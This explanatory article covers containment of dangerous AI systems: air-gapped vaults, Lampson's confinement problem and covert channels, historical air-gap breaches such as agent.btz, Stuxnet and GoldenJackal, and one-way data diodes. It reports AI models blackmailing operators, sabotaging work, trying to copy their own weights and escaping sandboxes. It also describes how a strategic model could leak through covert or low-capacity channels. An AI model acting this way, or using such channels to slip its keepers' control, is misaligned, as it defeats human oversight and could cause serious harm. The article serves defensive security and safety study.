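# Air-gapped and nested vaults for dangerous AI systems: one-way channels, layered isolation and the limits of security proofs

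## What is an AI vault meant to hold, and against whom?

An AI vault is a physically isolated facility for storing and running an AI system that its keepers consider too valuable or too dangerous to connect to the outside world. Its computers are air-gapped, meaning they have no network connection to anything outside, and its zones are nested, with the strictest rules at the centre. A vault is one kind of container, the general term for everything that separates an AI system from the world, including software, hardware, the building and the procedures staff follow.

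The main thing an AI vault holds is physically a file of model weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable hardware can run the model. RAND, the American research institute, treats the weights as the "crown jewels" of an AI company. Its 2024 report on protecting them identifies 38 ways to attack them and defines five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The highest level, Security Level 5 (SL5), should withstand attacks by the most capable states.

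A vault protects a model's weights much better than it protects the knowledge of how to make them, so a company could keep its weights safe and still lose much of its lead. That knowledge sits in source code, documents and people's heads, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

### Theft, tampering and a hostile model

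The most obvious threat is theft of the model's weights. Many of a model's safeguards are in the weights, so a thief could remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It is hard to know how reassuring this is, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a competent thief may leave no trace.

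Tampering means changing the weights where they are, or changing what goes into making them. An attacker might poison the training data or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave when it receives a particular input. Tampering is easiest for the developer's own staff, who have valid credentials and know the systems. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on such triggers, mentions an intern in China who allegedly sabotaged a training run by altering code, though it notes that information on the case is limited.

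A vault may also have to guard against the model itself. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that governments should treat AI models as possible insiders. Its definition of insider risk, taken from American security policy, has two elements, authorised access and actions that do damage "wittingly or unwittingly". Because the definition includes unwitting damage, a vault's keepers can guard against what a model does without first settling whether it has intentions. In research settings, models have blackmailed their operators, sabotaged work and tried to copy their own weights elsewhere, though the paper cautions that behaviour in such tests does not necessarily carry over to deployment. That caution lost some of its force in 2026, when OpenAI reported several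 real cases of agents (models that act through software tools) escaping their sandboxes during training. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) gives these escapes as the reason for its own container design.

These threats push a designer toward different choices even in a very simple facility. Suppose it is a single windowless room with one rack of computers, and the model's weights are on the rack's disks. Staff carry data and code in by hand, on other disks, through one hatch, and the model's answers leave on paper through another.

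To stop a thief, a vault must control what leaves it. The thief may first need to get something in, such as malicious software or a bribed technician, but the theft succeeds only when the weights come out. If only a few sheets of paper can leave each day, stealing the weights would be very difficult even if nothing restricted what came in, because the weights are enormous and a small fragment of them is worth little.

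Protecting a vault against tampering depends on controlling what enters it. Limiting the amount of incoming data helps less than one might hope, because a small quantity of well-chosen data or a short piece of code may do the damage. Inspecting incoming data is the obvious remedy, but doing so reliably is an unsolved problem. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires screening of all external data but acknowledges that the best available screening will not stop a sophisticated adversary.

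If the model is hostile, the vault's input and output channels are both dangerous. The model might send out its own weights, as a thief already inside the vault would. It could also do harm with a single page of output, such as a flawed design that engineers go on to build or advice that leads someone to relax a rule. Inputs are a risk because every document the staff give the model may tell it something about them and the vault, or carry a message from an accomplice. The staff can't close the output channel, because they built the vault to get answers from the model.

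### From sandbox to air gap

How well a container separates a program from everything else depends largely on what the two still share.

A sandbox uses software to limit what a program can reach. For AI agents, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends giving each component a restricted view of the file system, bounded network access and no credentials unless explicitly granted. The sandboxed program still shares an operating system with the programs outside. A bug in the kernel, the core of that operating system, can therefore let the program escape, and a modern kernel has millions of lines of code.

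A virtual machine gives the program its own operating system. A hypervisor, a layer of software or hardware beneath that system, controls the program's access to the real machine and presents it with what looks like a complete computer. An attacker who takes over the inner operating system must still get past the hypervisor to reach the real machine. But the virtual machine shares a processor and memory chips with the rest of the computer, so activity on one side can show up as small delays on the other.

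A separate machine ends that sharing but leaves the network and every service the machine can reach through it. An air gap removes the network too, so data moves only when a person moves it. In 2022, members of an industry forum on web certificates were still discussing whether their definition should say that the two systems have no physical connection or no physical *or wireless* connection. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes the exchange. Both wordings still allow a person to carry data between the systems, so an air-gapped computer that anyone uses still has traffic in and out.

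This order of strength applies only when the containers are built and maintained equally well. A separate machine on a badly run network may well be easier to escape than a carefully maintained virtual machine. The lower grades are also not holding up well against current AI. Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases of agents escaping both sandboxes and virtual machines through misconfigurations and ordinary bugs.

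A container's trusted computing base is the set of all parts that must work correctly for its security claim to hold. "Trusted" is slightly misleading, since it means only that the claim would fail if one of these parts did, whether or not anyone has good reason to trust that part. *Kairos* (2026), a design for confining AI agents, repeats the classic requirements that the base be tamper-proof, that every relevant action pass through it, and that it be small enough for someone to check.

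*Airlock* explicitly lists the components that must be trusted. The design runs an agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines, and relies on special processor features to isolate them from each other and from the host computer. The trusted components are the hardware, the firmware (the low-level software built into the machine), and the supervisor's entire virtual machine, including its kernel, the engines that apply the rules, the software that serves files and network connections, and the audit service. The host's operating system and hypervisor are not on the list, and the security claim holds even if they are malicious. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks and the misuse of outside services that the rules allow the agent to contact. The design reduces covert channels, but they do not claim that it eliminates them.

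Most agents use a model that runs on the servers of the company that made it. *Kairos* treats the link to that company as an internal channel and assumes that the company does not collude with an attacker. In this setup, the container encloses the agent's tools but not the model. A vault runs the model inside the isolated environment, so it does not need this assumption.

Higher grades of isolation remove software from the list of things that must not fail, but they add people to it. The official American definition of a trusted computing base, which NIST, the US standards agency, reproduces in its glossary, covers hardware, firmware and software "within a computer system". That definition is too narrow for the windowless room, whose security depends on the lock, the wall, and the people who carry the disks and read the answers.

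### Lampson's confinement problem

The theory behind AI vaults is older than the AI systems they are meant to hold. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a computer user can let an untrusted program work on private data without the program passing the data on. For example, a customer might give data to a tax calculator that somebody else owns. The program has to return its result to the customer, and the owner has to receive a bill, but nothing else about the customer's affairs should reach the owner.

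Unlike a calculation error, which produces wrong results, a leak generally leaves no evidence. Lampson therefore wanted a guarantee that no program could leak under confinement, however it was written, even if confinement stopped some programs from working.

He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

- **Storage channels** use places where the operating system keeps data. The service writes something there, and the owner, or a program belonging to the owner, reads it then or later.
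- **Legitimate channels** exist for a good reason and carry something extra. The bill is Lampson's example. If its total can be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, the choice of total can convey 10 bits, enough to pick out one of 1,024 prearranged messages.
- **Covert channels** were never meant to carry information at all. A program that works the machine harder at some moments than at others affects the speed of everything else on it, and an observer can read a message in the variation.

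Later writers also count misuse of storage as covert, so "covert channel" now usually means any path that a sender inside uses on purpose but the designers did not intend.

Lampson's rule of total isolation stops every leak by requiring that a confined program "shall make no calls on any other program". The operating system counts as another program, so the confined program may not ask it to open a file. Even input, output and sharing a processor involve the operating system and can leak information. The rule forbids nearly everything a program needs to do to be useful, and Lampson judged it "quite impractical".

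Lampson relaxed the rule in stages. A confined program may call other programs if they are also confined or if the customer trusts them. The operating system must be trusted, and it must close the storage channels one at a time. For the remaining channels he proposed masking, in which the customer decides what goes into each channel. For example, the customer calculates the bill from a published price list and the owner accepts or rejects it, so the service cannot influence the total. Masking machine load means slowing the program down or adding pointless activity until its outward behaviour matches a specification set in advance, which is very inefficient. Where the customer can tolerate some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting the channel's capacity instead. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little loss of performance, while closing covert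 ones carries an "unreasonable performance penalty", according to lecture slides from Purdue University.

Lampson's whole scheme depends on a complete list of the channels, and he doubted that any rigorous method could produce one for a system of even moderate complexity.

Confinement is harder still when the confined program can reason. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that a cap on capacity limits how much information gets out but not how much harm it does. An ordinary program doesn't select which fragments of a customer's record to leak. A strategic sender can pick the single most damaging fact, such as whether a person meets some security criterion, and that may take only one bit. This requires the sender and receiver to share enough background to settle on the same fact without discussing it. Schroeder de Witt grants that a cap still limits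 the harm when that harm is spread over many bits. This is true of the weights, so a cap is a better defence against their theft than against a short, well-chosen message.

### From boxing an AI to guarding a vault

People wrote about controlling a machine cleverer than its makers before anyone connected the idea with Lampson's problem. The statistician I. J. Good imagined "futuristic oracles" that would tackle the hardest questions of science. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he wanted there eventually to be only one, under United Nations control, because several machines might come into conflict. Three years later Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This proviso, which a book extract in Gizmodo complains that most quotations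 leave out, relies on the machine to solve the problem of controlling it.

People in online discussions later used the name "AI boxing" for proposals to isolate a powerful AI and allow it only limited communication with a human contact. In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Bloom and Multicore divide the problem into keeping the AI from acting on the world and keeping it from persuading somebody to let it out. A few enthusiasts tested the second part by role-play. A related proposal was the oracle, an AI that only answers questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* judged oracles safer than general-purpose AIs but still not particularly safe, because the people who consult them can be manipulated or simply come to depend on them.

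Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, brought the two lines of thought together. The philosopher David Chalmers had raised the question of a "leakproof" singularity, in which advanced AI would develop inside a sealed virtual world. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), Yampolskiy set out to make that question precise as an AI confinement problem and to propose a protocol for it. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he calls long-term secure confinement unlikely and hopes only to give researchers "a little more time".

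The same essay adopts Lampson's rules and gives a text terminal as an example of a legitimate channel. Lampson's customer could safely read the result, because the danger lay in what reached the owner. But the keepers of a hostile AI are themselves at risk from what it writes. Masking also fails, because it would require them to determine the AI's answer in advance, and if they could do that they would not need the AI.

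Security engineers came to the same problem through their work on spies. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats a bribed employee and a misbehaving model as two routes to an unauthorised copy of the weights, once the model works inside the company that built it and has access to code and internal systems. Limiting how much data can leave the room helps against both, as does requiring two people to approve anything that goes out. Thiergart and colleagues write that defences against misaligned AI "substantially overlap" with defences against states.

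Defences against weight theft only partly overlap with defences against a hostile model. Encryption protects the weights if someone steals the disks, but it does not contain a running model, because the hardware must decrypt the weights to run it. Hardware that hides a program's memory from the host computer is valuable when the host may be compromised, but it also hides that memory from any monitor on the host. A defence against theft can release the model's answers once it has established that they do not contain the weights, whereas designs that assume a hostile model, such as Guillotine, must treat even its ordinary traffic as suspect. The first draft of the SL5 standard includes no measures specific to misaligned AI and leaves them to later revisions.

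## What does the history of air-gapped systems show?

Armies, intelligence agencies and power plants were isolating their most important computers long before anyone proposed a vault for AI. They ran into two problems. Isolated machines give off signals that someone outside can pick up, and the people who work with them carry things in and out.

### Emissions and the red/black rule

A machine that processes a secret message electrically may give off a sound or a faint radio signal that varies with the message. NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, gave this problem the cover name TEMPEST. According to NSA's *TEMPEST*, a declassified internal history, a researcher at Bell Laboratories discovered it by accident during the Second World War. Each time a cipher machine advanced a step, an instrument in a distant part of the laboratory registered a spike, and the researcher could use the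 spikes to read the message that the machine was encrypting.

The Army Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit such weak signals outside a laboratory. Bell's engineers set up about 80 feet from the Corps's cipher centre in New York, recorded for an hour, and three or four hours later produced about 75% of the text. They then proposed shielding the machines, filtering the power and signal lines, and masking, a cruder version of what Lampson later proposed for computer programs. But the shielded machine did not shed heat well, and its casing made it harder to repair and operate. The Corps rejected it and told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across instead. After the war the staff dispersed, and the problem was apparently forgotten until 1951, when the CIA tested the same type of machine and read its messages a quarter of a mile down the signal line.

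Under the rules that followed, each station had to control the ground for 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teleprinters at once so that their signals obscured one another, or get a waiver. NSA concedes that the 200-foot figure was "quite arbitrary". It was the largest zone that most stations could reasonably maintain, and nobody had hard evidence that interception was impractical beyond it. In 1962 an American officer in Japan found a concealed antenna roughly 100 feet from a cipher centre, well inside the zone, but it had disappeared by the next day.

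Countermeasures sometimes made eavesdropping easier. Ordinary acoustic tiles kept sound from leaving a room, but they also reduced echoes, so a microphone hidden inside the room picked up the machines more clearly.

The NSA found that a machine's signal could also leak onto a nearby telephone line, power line or water pipe, which might carry it a mile or more. Red/black separation is meant to prevent this. "Red" equipment handles secrets in readable form, and "black" equipment handles only encrypted or unclassified material. Installers use separate cables and filtered power to keep red signals off black lines. In an AI vault, the computers running the model would be red, since they hold the decrypted weights.

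Interception has become cheaper since then. *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays*, from the University of Cambridge, reports that amateurs can obtain the necessary hardware and that some flat screens are at least as vulnerable as the old picture tubes. Yet the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that current standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emissions outside classified settings, so an AI company could comply with all the usual standards and still have little protection.

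### Shielded rooms and isolated plants

The United States now regulates the whole room where its most sensitive intelligence is handled. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2010, requires agencies to keep and discuss this material only in accredited facilities. The accompanying specifications cover walls, doors, ducts, alarms, sound insulation and the electronic devices that people may bring in. A TEMPEST specialist assesses each site and recommends radio shielding only where the equipment, location and threat justify it.

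Industrial plants isolate their control systems mainly to prevent wrong commands, which could damage machinery or hurt people, rather than to protect secrets. A 2009 rule of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires nuclear plants to protect the digital systems on which safety, security and emergency response depend. The commission's guidance arranges a plant's networks in levels and allows data to flow only outwards from the innermost ones, which plants often enforce with data diodes. The mandatory standards for the North American power grid are looser. They require a defined perimeter with controlled entry points but not an air gap, and they include rules for the laptops and removable drives that maintenance staff connect.

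Those drives and laptops matter because an isolated control system still needs engineers. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* describes how engineers usually program industrial controllers from Windows computers that have no connection to the internet or even to the plant's internal network. Someone therefore has to carry in new settings and software by hand.

### Agent.btz and Operation Buckshot Yankee

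In October 2008, NSA analysts found a malicious program called agent.btz on the network that the US Defense and State departments use for secret material. The program had also infected the network that carries top-secret intelligence. William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, later said that until then "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated" (Pentagon news service, *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*).

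The networks were not strictly air-gapped. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, points out that both had very limited connections to the public internet. But the program came in on an infected flash drive, put into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, according to the first official account, Lynn's *Defending a New Domain* (2010). The Pentagon said somebody was using the drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Nakashima (2011), in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, gives a less official version, in which a soldier, official or contractor in Afghanistan probably used a drive at an internet café and then in a classified machine. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the one that started the infection.

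They also could not tell how long the program had been inside. It had reached the military computers of a NATO government by June 2008, four months before the NSA found it on the American networks. An analyst noticed it only because it kept trying to contact an outside computer for instructions.

According to Nakashima, officials found no evidence that the program ever got through or that any secret documents reached an enemy. The weak connection to the internet may be part of the reason. If so, the isolation helped protect the secrets even though it failed to keep the program out.

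It is still unclear whether anyone targeted these networks. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but some of the officers who cleaned up the infection told Shachtman they could not substantiate this. The program was a variant of a worm that one security company had rated a very low risk. *Many Hands in the Cookie Jar* (Hodgson, Shokh and Balk, 2022), a RAND study that drew on interviews with former officials, found opinion still divided. "We did this to ourselves," one former official said. An accident would be the more worrying explanation for anyone designing a vault, since it would mean that a mediocre program got into top-secret networks without anyone directing it there.

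The Pentagon took about 14 months to remove the program, in an effort called Operation Buckshot Yankee. In November 2008 it banned thumb drives across the department, and the ban lasted until February 2010. Officers in the field objected strongly, because many relied on the drives to download combat imagery and share reports. The general in charge of Strategic Command asked how many computers were on the network and still had no answer after more than a month. The department then sped up the installation of monitoring software on individual machines and made security training and software updates mandatory. It also created Cyber Command, which some officials had already wanted. Lynn also described a new approach, in which defenders have to hunt for intruders inside their own networks because some will always get past the boundary.

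### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a program built to sabotage the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, is the best-known attack on an isolated network. Most observers believe the United States and Israel made it. It reprogrammed the controllers that ran the plant's centrifuges, hid the changes from the operators, and damaged hundreds of centrifuges.

Each copy of Stuxnet recorded the computers it had passed through. From the samples they recovered, Symantec's analysts traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organisations that all had a presence in Iran. They suggested that a contractor or an insider then took Stuxnet into the plant, perhaps on a removable drive, but they labelled this scenario speculation. Ralph Langner, a control-systems specialist who analysed the program in detail, was more confident. In a passage that Schneier (2013) quotes in *More on Stuxnet*, he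 argues that the attackers avoided the plant's defences by infecting "soft targets with legitimate access", contractors with weaker security whose staff would sooner or later carry their drives and devices inside.

In 2019 two journalists wrote that a mechanic from a front company, recruited by Dutch intelligence, had released Stuxnet at Natanz. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* named a Dutch engineer instead, according to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*. One of the newspaper's sources claimed that the program had arrived on a water pump the engineer installed. Langner objected that a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet, and SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump* leaves open whether the pump, a flash drive or both were involved. The accounts may be compatible, since there were several versions of the program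 over several years. In each account, the program came in with someone the plant had admitted to do a job.

Stuxnet went unnoticed for at least two and a half years. A security company first reported it in June 2010, and the earliest copy analysts had then dated from June 2009. Symantec later found an older version that was in circulation by November 2007 and in development by November 2005. That version spread only through the project files engineers use to program controllers. Later versions copied themselves much more freely, and by the end of September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers. This wide spread probably led to Stuxnet's discovery. Langner similarly observes that the more sophisticated of its two sabotage methods came first, and that the simpler one, which followed years later, was discovered comparatively quickly.

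After the discovery, Microsoft fixed the flaws that Stuxnet had used, and the issuer of two stolen digital certificates revoked them. Iran seems to have blocked infected computers from contacting the outside. Elsewhere, many companies responded with more air gaps, antivirus software and security updates. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge*, written three years after the discovery, treats this as evidence that they had not understood the attack. On Langner's account of the contractors, an extra air gap does little if they still carry their equipment across it.

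A vault that controlled only outgoing data would not have stopped Stuxnet, which did its damage without sending anything out. Its makers assumed that the computers they most wanted to reach would have no internet connection, so they built everything needed for the sabotage into the program.

### Seventeen frameworks and GoldenJackal

Famous cases like Agent.btz and Stuxnet may be unusual. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) made a broader comparison, covering all publicly known malware frameworks for attacking air-gapped networks. A framework is a set of programs that work together, and ESET included only those with a hidden, offline way of communicating across the gap. It counted 17 over about 15 years, including four that came to light in the first half of 2020.

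All 17 used USB drives to cross the gap and attacked Windows computers. All were built for espionage, and at least one was also built for sabotage. ESET found no confirmed case of an attacker using radio, sound or any other covert physical channel, though academic researchers have repeatedly shown that such channels are possible.

Most of the frameworks, which ESET calls "connected", had a component on an internet-connected computer in the same organisation. This component waited for somebody to plug in a drive, which staff then carried to the isolated network in the normal course of their work. The rarer "offline" frameworks used no connected computer, and the evidence pointed to an on-site operator or collaborator who prepared the drive and collected the results.

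About half of the frameworks could only send information out, so their makers had to decide in advance which files to look for and could not correct a mistake. The rest could also receive commands by drive, but most accepted only a few simple ones.

A later case shows how long such an operation can stay hidden. GoldenJackal is a cyberespionage group of unknown nationality that attacks governments and diplomats. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes the group's attacks on air-gapped systems at a South Asian embassy in Belarus, from August 2019, and at a government organisation in a European Union country, between May 2022 and March 2024. The group built a separate set of tools for each target.

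The embassy attack also used USB drives. Staff moved a drive back and forth between a connected computer and an isolated one, and it took information out on one trip and brought new programs in on the next. A user had to open a disguised file for the isolated computer to be infected the first time. After that, the staff's continued use of the drive in effect gave the attackers a slow two-way network link to the isolated computer.

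ESET recognised the 2019 attack only after finding unfamiliar tools in May 2022, almost three years later, and working backwards from them. It could not establish how the group first got into either organisation. It inferred that some program must have copied files from the isolated computers onto the drives, but it never found one.

ESET did not name the victims, and what they changed afterwards is not public. In general advice from 2021, ESET recommended removing or disabling USB ports wherever possible, cleaning every drive before it reaches an isolated machine, preventing programs from running directly off a drive, and inspecting the isolated systems regularly. It also suggested keeping email off the connected computers, since attackers often get in through email.

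### How much the known cases can prove

Most known crossings followed a path that people had kept open for their own work. The connected frameworks depended on staff who moved files between networks. Stuxnet very probably came in with people who serviced or equipped the plant. Agent.btz also fits if the Pentagon's account is right, but a little less well if someone was breaking the rules at an internet café. The offline frameworks are the clearest exception, because they seem to have relied on a person who was there to help the attacker.

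This pattern is partly true by definition, because anything that gets into a network with no connections must come with a person, a delivery or a signal through the air or wiring. It is more informative that attackers with the resources of a state kept choosing the USB drive, presumably because it was the easiest option. If defenders blocked USB drives, attackers might turn to the channels that ESET has not yet seen in use.

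The evidence is also skewed towards drives. Security companies learn about new malware mainly from reports sent by their products on customers' computers, and ESET acknowledges that air-gapped systems send no such reports. A USB attack usually touches a connected computer at some point, where it may be noticed. An antenna across the street touches no computer, and ESET's list would have excluded it anyway because the list covers only malware. The antenna in Japan and the microphones that American officials found in their Moscow embassy in 1964 suggest that intelligence services took emissions seriously, and the absence of such cases from a list of malware is weak evidence that they had stopped doing so.

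Three of the 17 frameworks are known only from leaked documents, which describe them as in use between 2013 and 2016. ESET has never found a copy of any of the three. Without the leak, the known total would be 14, and there is no reason to think the leak covered everything.

The times to discovery are probably too short as well, because they include only attacks that somebody has discovered. If each crossing had a 10% chance of exposure per year, 59% of them (0.9⁵) would still be secret after five years, and an average over the other 41% would make detection look much faster than it is. The true rate of exposure is unknown, but it must be lower for quiet attacks than for noisy ones. Agent.btz kept trying to contact outside servers, and Stuxnet spread to computers around the world. An attack that did neither could have stayed hidden much longer.

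The (public) record is also biased in the other direction, because an air gap that has held for 30 years makes no news and its owner has good reason not to advertise it. Nobody knows how many air-gapped networks exist, so the 17 frameworks can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The known cases show that capable attackers can cross a gap with regular traffic and stay hidden for years, but not that this happens to many such networks.

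There is some evidence that isolation helps. According to ESET, only advanced, typically state-backed groups have built malware frameworks for attacking air-gapped networks, because breaching one takes far more resources than breaching a connected network. It is unclear how much more. Symantec guessed that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. A source told *De Volkskrant* that it cost one to two billion dollars, but two experienced malware researchers interviewed by SecurityWeek doubted that figure. Even the lower estimate is beyond most criminals. But an AI vault has to withstand states, which have the resources for either.

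### When the attacker starts inside

Almost everything about the carriers also applies to an AI vault, because its staff will need to bring in data, software updates and replacement parts, and will want to take results out. Going without updates is also risky. An ESET researcher warned in 2021 that an air gap does not stop attackers from exploiting outdated systems. The staff therefore have to choose between leaving old flaws unfixed and regularly bringing in new software that an attacker may already have compromised.

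What people carry out of an air-gapped site may also be more valuable than in the past. Long training runs save checkpoints so that work can resume after a failure, and the Foundation for American Innovation points out that a checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. The size of the weights offers much less protection if staff routinely carry backups out of the building, because a large disk full of weights then looks like any other delivery.

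Detection is likely to be harder than it was for the Pentagon. NSA analysts found agent.btz by watching network traffic, but the Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring methods that work in an ordinary company may be infeasible for the volume of data moving within a training cluster.

The main difference is that a hostile model starts inside the isolated network, whereas most attackers in these cases started outside. They had to get a program into a network they could not see, have it work there with little or no supervision, and bring the results back. A hostile model already has permission to run on the isolated computers, as did the AI agents that escaped from their sandboxes in 2026. The model could also look around, notice that a plan had failed and try something else, which the one-way frameworks could not do.

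The model would also have disadvantages. The connected frameworks relied on an infected computer outside to collect the stolen files and pass them on to people who knew how to use them. A model acting alone would have to arrange all of this from inside, using only the information about the outside world that came from its training and its keepers. The keepers can also pause it, examine it and restore an earlier copy, which no defender could do to the people behind GoldenJackal.

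The closest precedent is therefore a human insider. While the Pentagon was strengthening its networks after agent.btz, someone copied a huge amount of information from one of its classified networks and gave it to WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes secret documents. The government charged an army intelligence analyst over the leak, which, as Nakashima notes, the new defences did not prevent. The Pentagon had put much of its effort into keeping a foreign program out, and the analyst already had permission to read the files.

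## How does a one-way data channel work, and which way should it point?

A USB drive that carries files into an isolated network usually comes out again, and at the embassy in Belarus, GoldenJackal used the return trip to steal files. A data diode is a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. It can replace the drive for moving files either in or out without opening a path the other way, and whoever installs it has to choose the direction.

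### The optical data diode

An ordinary fibre-optic link uses two strands of glass, one for each direction. The device at each end has a transmitter, which flashes light into the outgoing strand, and a sensor, which reads the incoming one. A data diode is the same link with one strand missing. Stevens (1999), in *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode*, calls the missing strand the essential part of the design. Builders often also remove the sensor from the sending side and the transmitter from the receiving side, as *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes.

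Standard network equipment will not transmit unless its sensor is receiving light, because darkness normally means a broken link. Stevens solved this with a third device that only shone an empty signal at the sender. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, used a splitter to feed the sender a copy of its own light, and covered the receiving side's unused transmitter with electrical tape. Their parts cost about $70, while some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000.

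Software is harder to adapt, because most network protocols need replies. TCP, the protocol behind most web and email traffic, begins with an exchange of greetings and continues with a stream of receipts, and it gives up if they stop. A diode therefore has a proxy, a computer that stands in for the missing partner, at each end:

1. The sending proxy holds a normal two-way TCP conversation with the source and acknowledges the data itself.
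2. It repacks the contents in UDP, a simpler protocol that expects no reply, and transmits them through the fibre.
3. The receiving proxy reassembles the data and opens a separate TCP conversation with the destination, in which it plays the part of the source.
4. Replies from the destination stop at the receiving proxy.

The source gets its receipts in step 1, before the data has crossed, so it gets them even when the file never arrives.

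Stevens's claim that the link is one-way requires only that no fibre runs from the receiving side's transmitter back to the sender, and that nobody has swapped the receiving sensor for a part that also emits light. An inspector can check for the fibre by looking, and malicious software on both computers would not affect either condition. A firewall can also be set to pass traffic one way, but it relies on software that an attacker may be able to exploit or reconfigure. The trusted computing base for the diode's one-way claim contains no software, but it includes the locked door that keeps people from plugging in another cable.

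### From defence laboratories to power plants

The researcher Fred Cohen described a "digital diode" in 1988. Much of the early engineering took place in Australia's defence research organisation, where Stevens worked. In 1992 Mark Anderson, a scientist there, was the principal inventor of Starlight, a system that let people on a secure computer use the internet without exposing the computer's secrets. More than 4,500 of the devices were in daily use by October 2002, according to DST Group's *Starlight*, the organisation's own account. In 2005 one Starlight product became the first security device to receive the highest American certification, which required the Australians to supply mathematical proofs that the design met its security objectives.

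Military and intelligence agencies usually point their diodes inward, from a less secret network to a more secret one. Analysts on the secret side can then receive public data without opening a route for secrets to leave.

Nuclear plants point one-way channels outward. Owl Cyber Defense (2019), a manufacturer, describes a plant that continuously copies its operating records from the control network to the office network. Managers can read the copies, but neither they nor an intruder on the office network can reach the controls through that link. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes this arrangement in its guidance, but its *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) states that plants need not follow such guides if they can meet the commission's rules another way.

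### Sending without acknowledgements

On an ordinary network, a receiver that misses a packet requests it again. A data diode carries no requests back to the sender, so even a low rate of loss can ruin a large file.

Suppose that a file consists of 1,000 packets and that each has a 1% chance of being lost, independently of the others. The file is complete only if every packet arrives, and the probability of that is

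0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004%.

That is roughly one success in 23,000 attempts. If the sender transmits every packet twice, a packet is missing only when both copies are lost, which happens with probability 0.01², or 0.0001. The whole file then arrives with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Sending three copies raises this to about 99.9%, but takes three times as long as sending one.

Forward error correction is more reliable and needs less extra data. The sender adds spare packets calculated from the data, and the receiver uses them to work out what is missing. In the simplest version, one spare packet is the sum of ten others, so a receiver that has lost one of the ten can recover it by subtraction. Better codes let the receiver rebuild a 1,000-packet file from any 1,000 of the packets sent. With 25 spares, the transfer then fails only if more than 25 of the 1,025 packets are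 lost. On average about ten are lost, and the chance of success is above 99.99%. The spares add 2.5% to the data sent.

These calculations assume independent losses, but on real diodes losses come in clusters. Story and den Besten sent terabytes through their $70 device and found that 99.99% of the losses on Linux happened because the receiving program was too slow to collect packets that had already arrived. Other causes lost about one packet in 50 million, so 1% would be a very high loss rate for a real diode. But a single fault often destroyed dozens of neighbouring packets. For a given average loss rate, clustering makes the 0.004% figure too pessimistic, because the same number of losses falls on fewer files. It also makes a second copy much less useful if it is sent right after the first.

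Story and den Besten therefore wrote a program that sends a block of 100 packets and then repeats the block, so the two copies of each packet are 100 places apart. At full speed on Linux, 0.38% of transfers failed when the program sent everything once, and none of 10,000 failed when it sent everything twice.

Clustered losses also weaken error correction. Story and den Besten tested lidi, a program from the French cybersecurity agency, which by default adds 2% spare data, or about ten spare packets for every block of 500. About 0.7% of transfers failed. Failed transfers in which the receiver had fallen behind had typically lost more than 50 packets. With 50% spare data, all 10,000 transfers succeeded.

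Sending more slowly doesn't always help a slow receiver keep up, though Stevens recommends it. With one simple receiving program, Story and den Besten saw 99.6% of transfers succeed at full speed but only 33% when they capped the speed at 500 megabits per second.

To detect missing data, Stevens gave every file and email a serial number, so that the receiving side could list the gaps and the sending side could transmit those items again. The list has to travel outside the network, because an electronic link back could become a covert channel. If a person carries the list, the channel is slower but still open. A hostile program that controls the receiving computer can falsely report an item as missing, and a request for one item out of 1,000 can convey almost 10 bits, as much as the bill in Lampson's example.

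### The Pump

The US Naval Research Laboratory designed the Pump to allow acknowledgements while limiting what they could reveal. The device passes messages from an open network to a secret one. Kang and Moskowitz (1993) wanted to avoid building either "a secure brick or a leaky vault" in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*.

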